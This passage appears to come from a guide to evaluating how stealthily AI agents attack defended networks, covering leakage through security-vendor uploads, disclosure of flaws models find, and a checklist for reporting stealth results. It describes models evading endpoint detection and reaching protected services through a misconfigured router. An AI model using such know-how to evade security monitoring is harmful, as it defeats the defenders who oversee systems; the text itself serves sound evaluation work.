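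Uploads may also disclose how an unreleased model attacks. Turning off sample uploads only partly prevents this, because EDR records typically include the commands the AI agent typed. Public scanning services are riskier. VirusTotal, for example, shares submitted files with security companies and paying subscribers, and some subscribers may not be defenders. A written agreement with the vendor could limit who sees the material and how long the vendor keeps it, though a small evaluator may not have the leverage to get one.

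If a model finds a real weakness in a widely used product, however, evaluators shouldn't keep it secret, because the maker needs to know. OpenAI, for example, reported the vulnerabilities that its models had found in the package proxy. Evaluators can disclose such findings after the series ends, when doing so won't affect their results, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### What a stealth report should state

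AISI's account of Zero Energy is a good model because it lists conditions that favoured the attacker. As Help Net Security notes, AISI disclosed that Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored sign-in secrets, was off because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected services from their starting machine.

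The report should describe the network as it was during the test, even if that differs from the plan. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test environment that could reach the public internet although its builders meant to isolate it. The article argues that every evaluation should leave a record of its configuration. With that record, the evaluator can work out which runs were affected if somebody discovers a fault months later.

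A report of measured stealth should state:

- the security products, with their versions, licences, settings and the date of their last content update, including any protections that the builders turned off;
- which vendor servers the defended computers could reach, and the results of the connection checks before and after each run;
- what internet access the attacker had, and whether its instructions told it to avoid detection;
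- how old the range was, how much activity each baseline detector had observed, and what produced that activity;
- how long observation lasted after the attacker's first action, and the results of any later replay;
- what counted as a detection, who or what read the alerts, and whether the product could block;
- the number of runs and the number without a detection, as well as any figure by steps;
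- alerts from runs without an attacker, and proof that the product detected a known attack on the same range;
- the order of the runs, what the evaluators reset between them (on the vendor's servers as well as in the range), and which files or records the vendor received.
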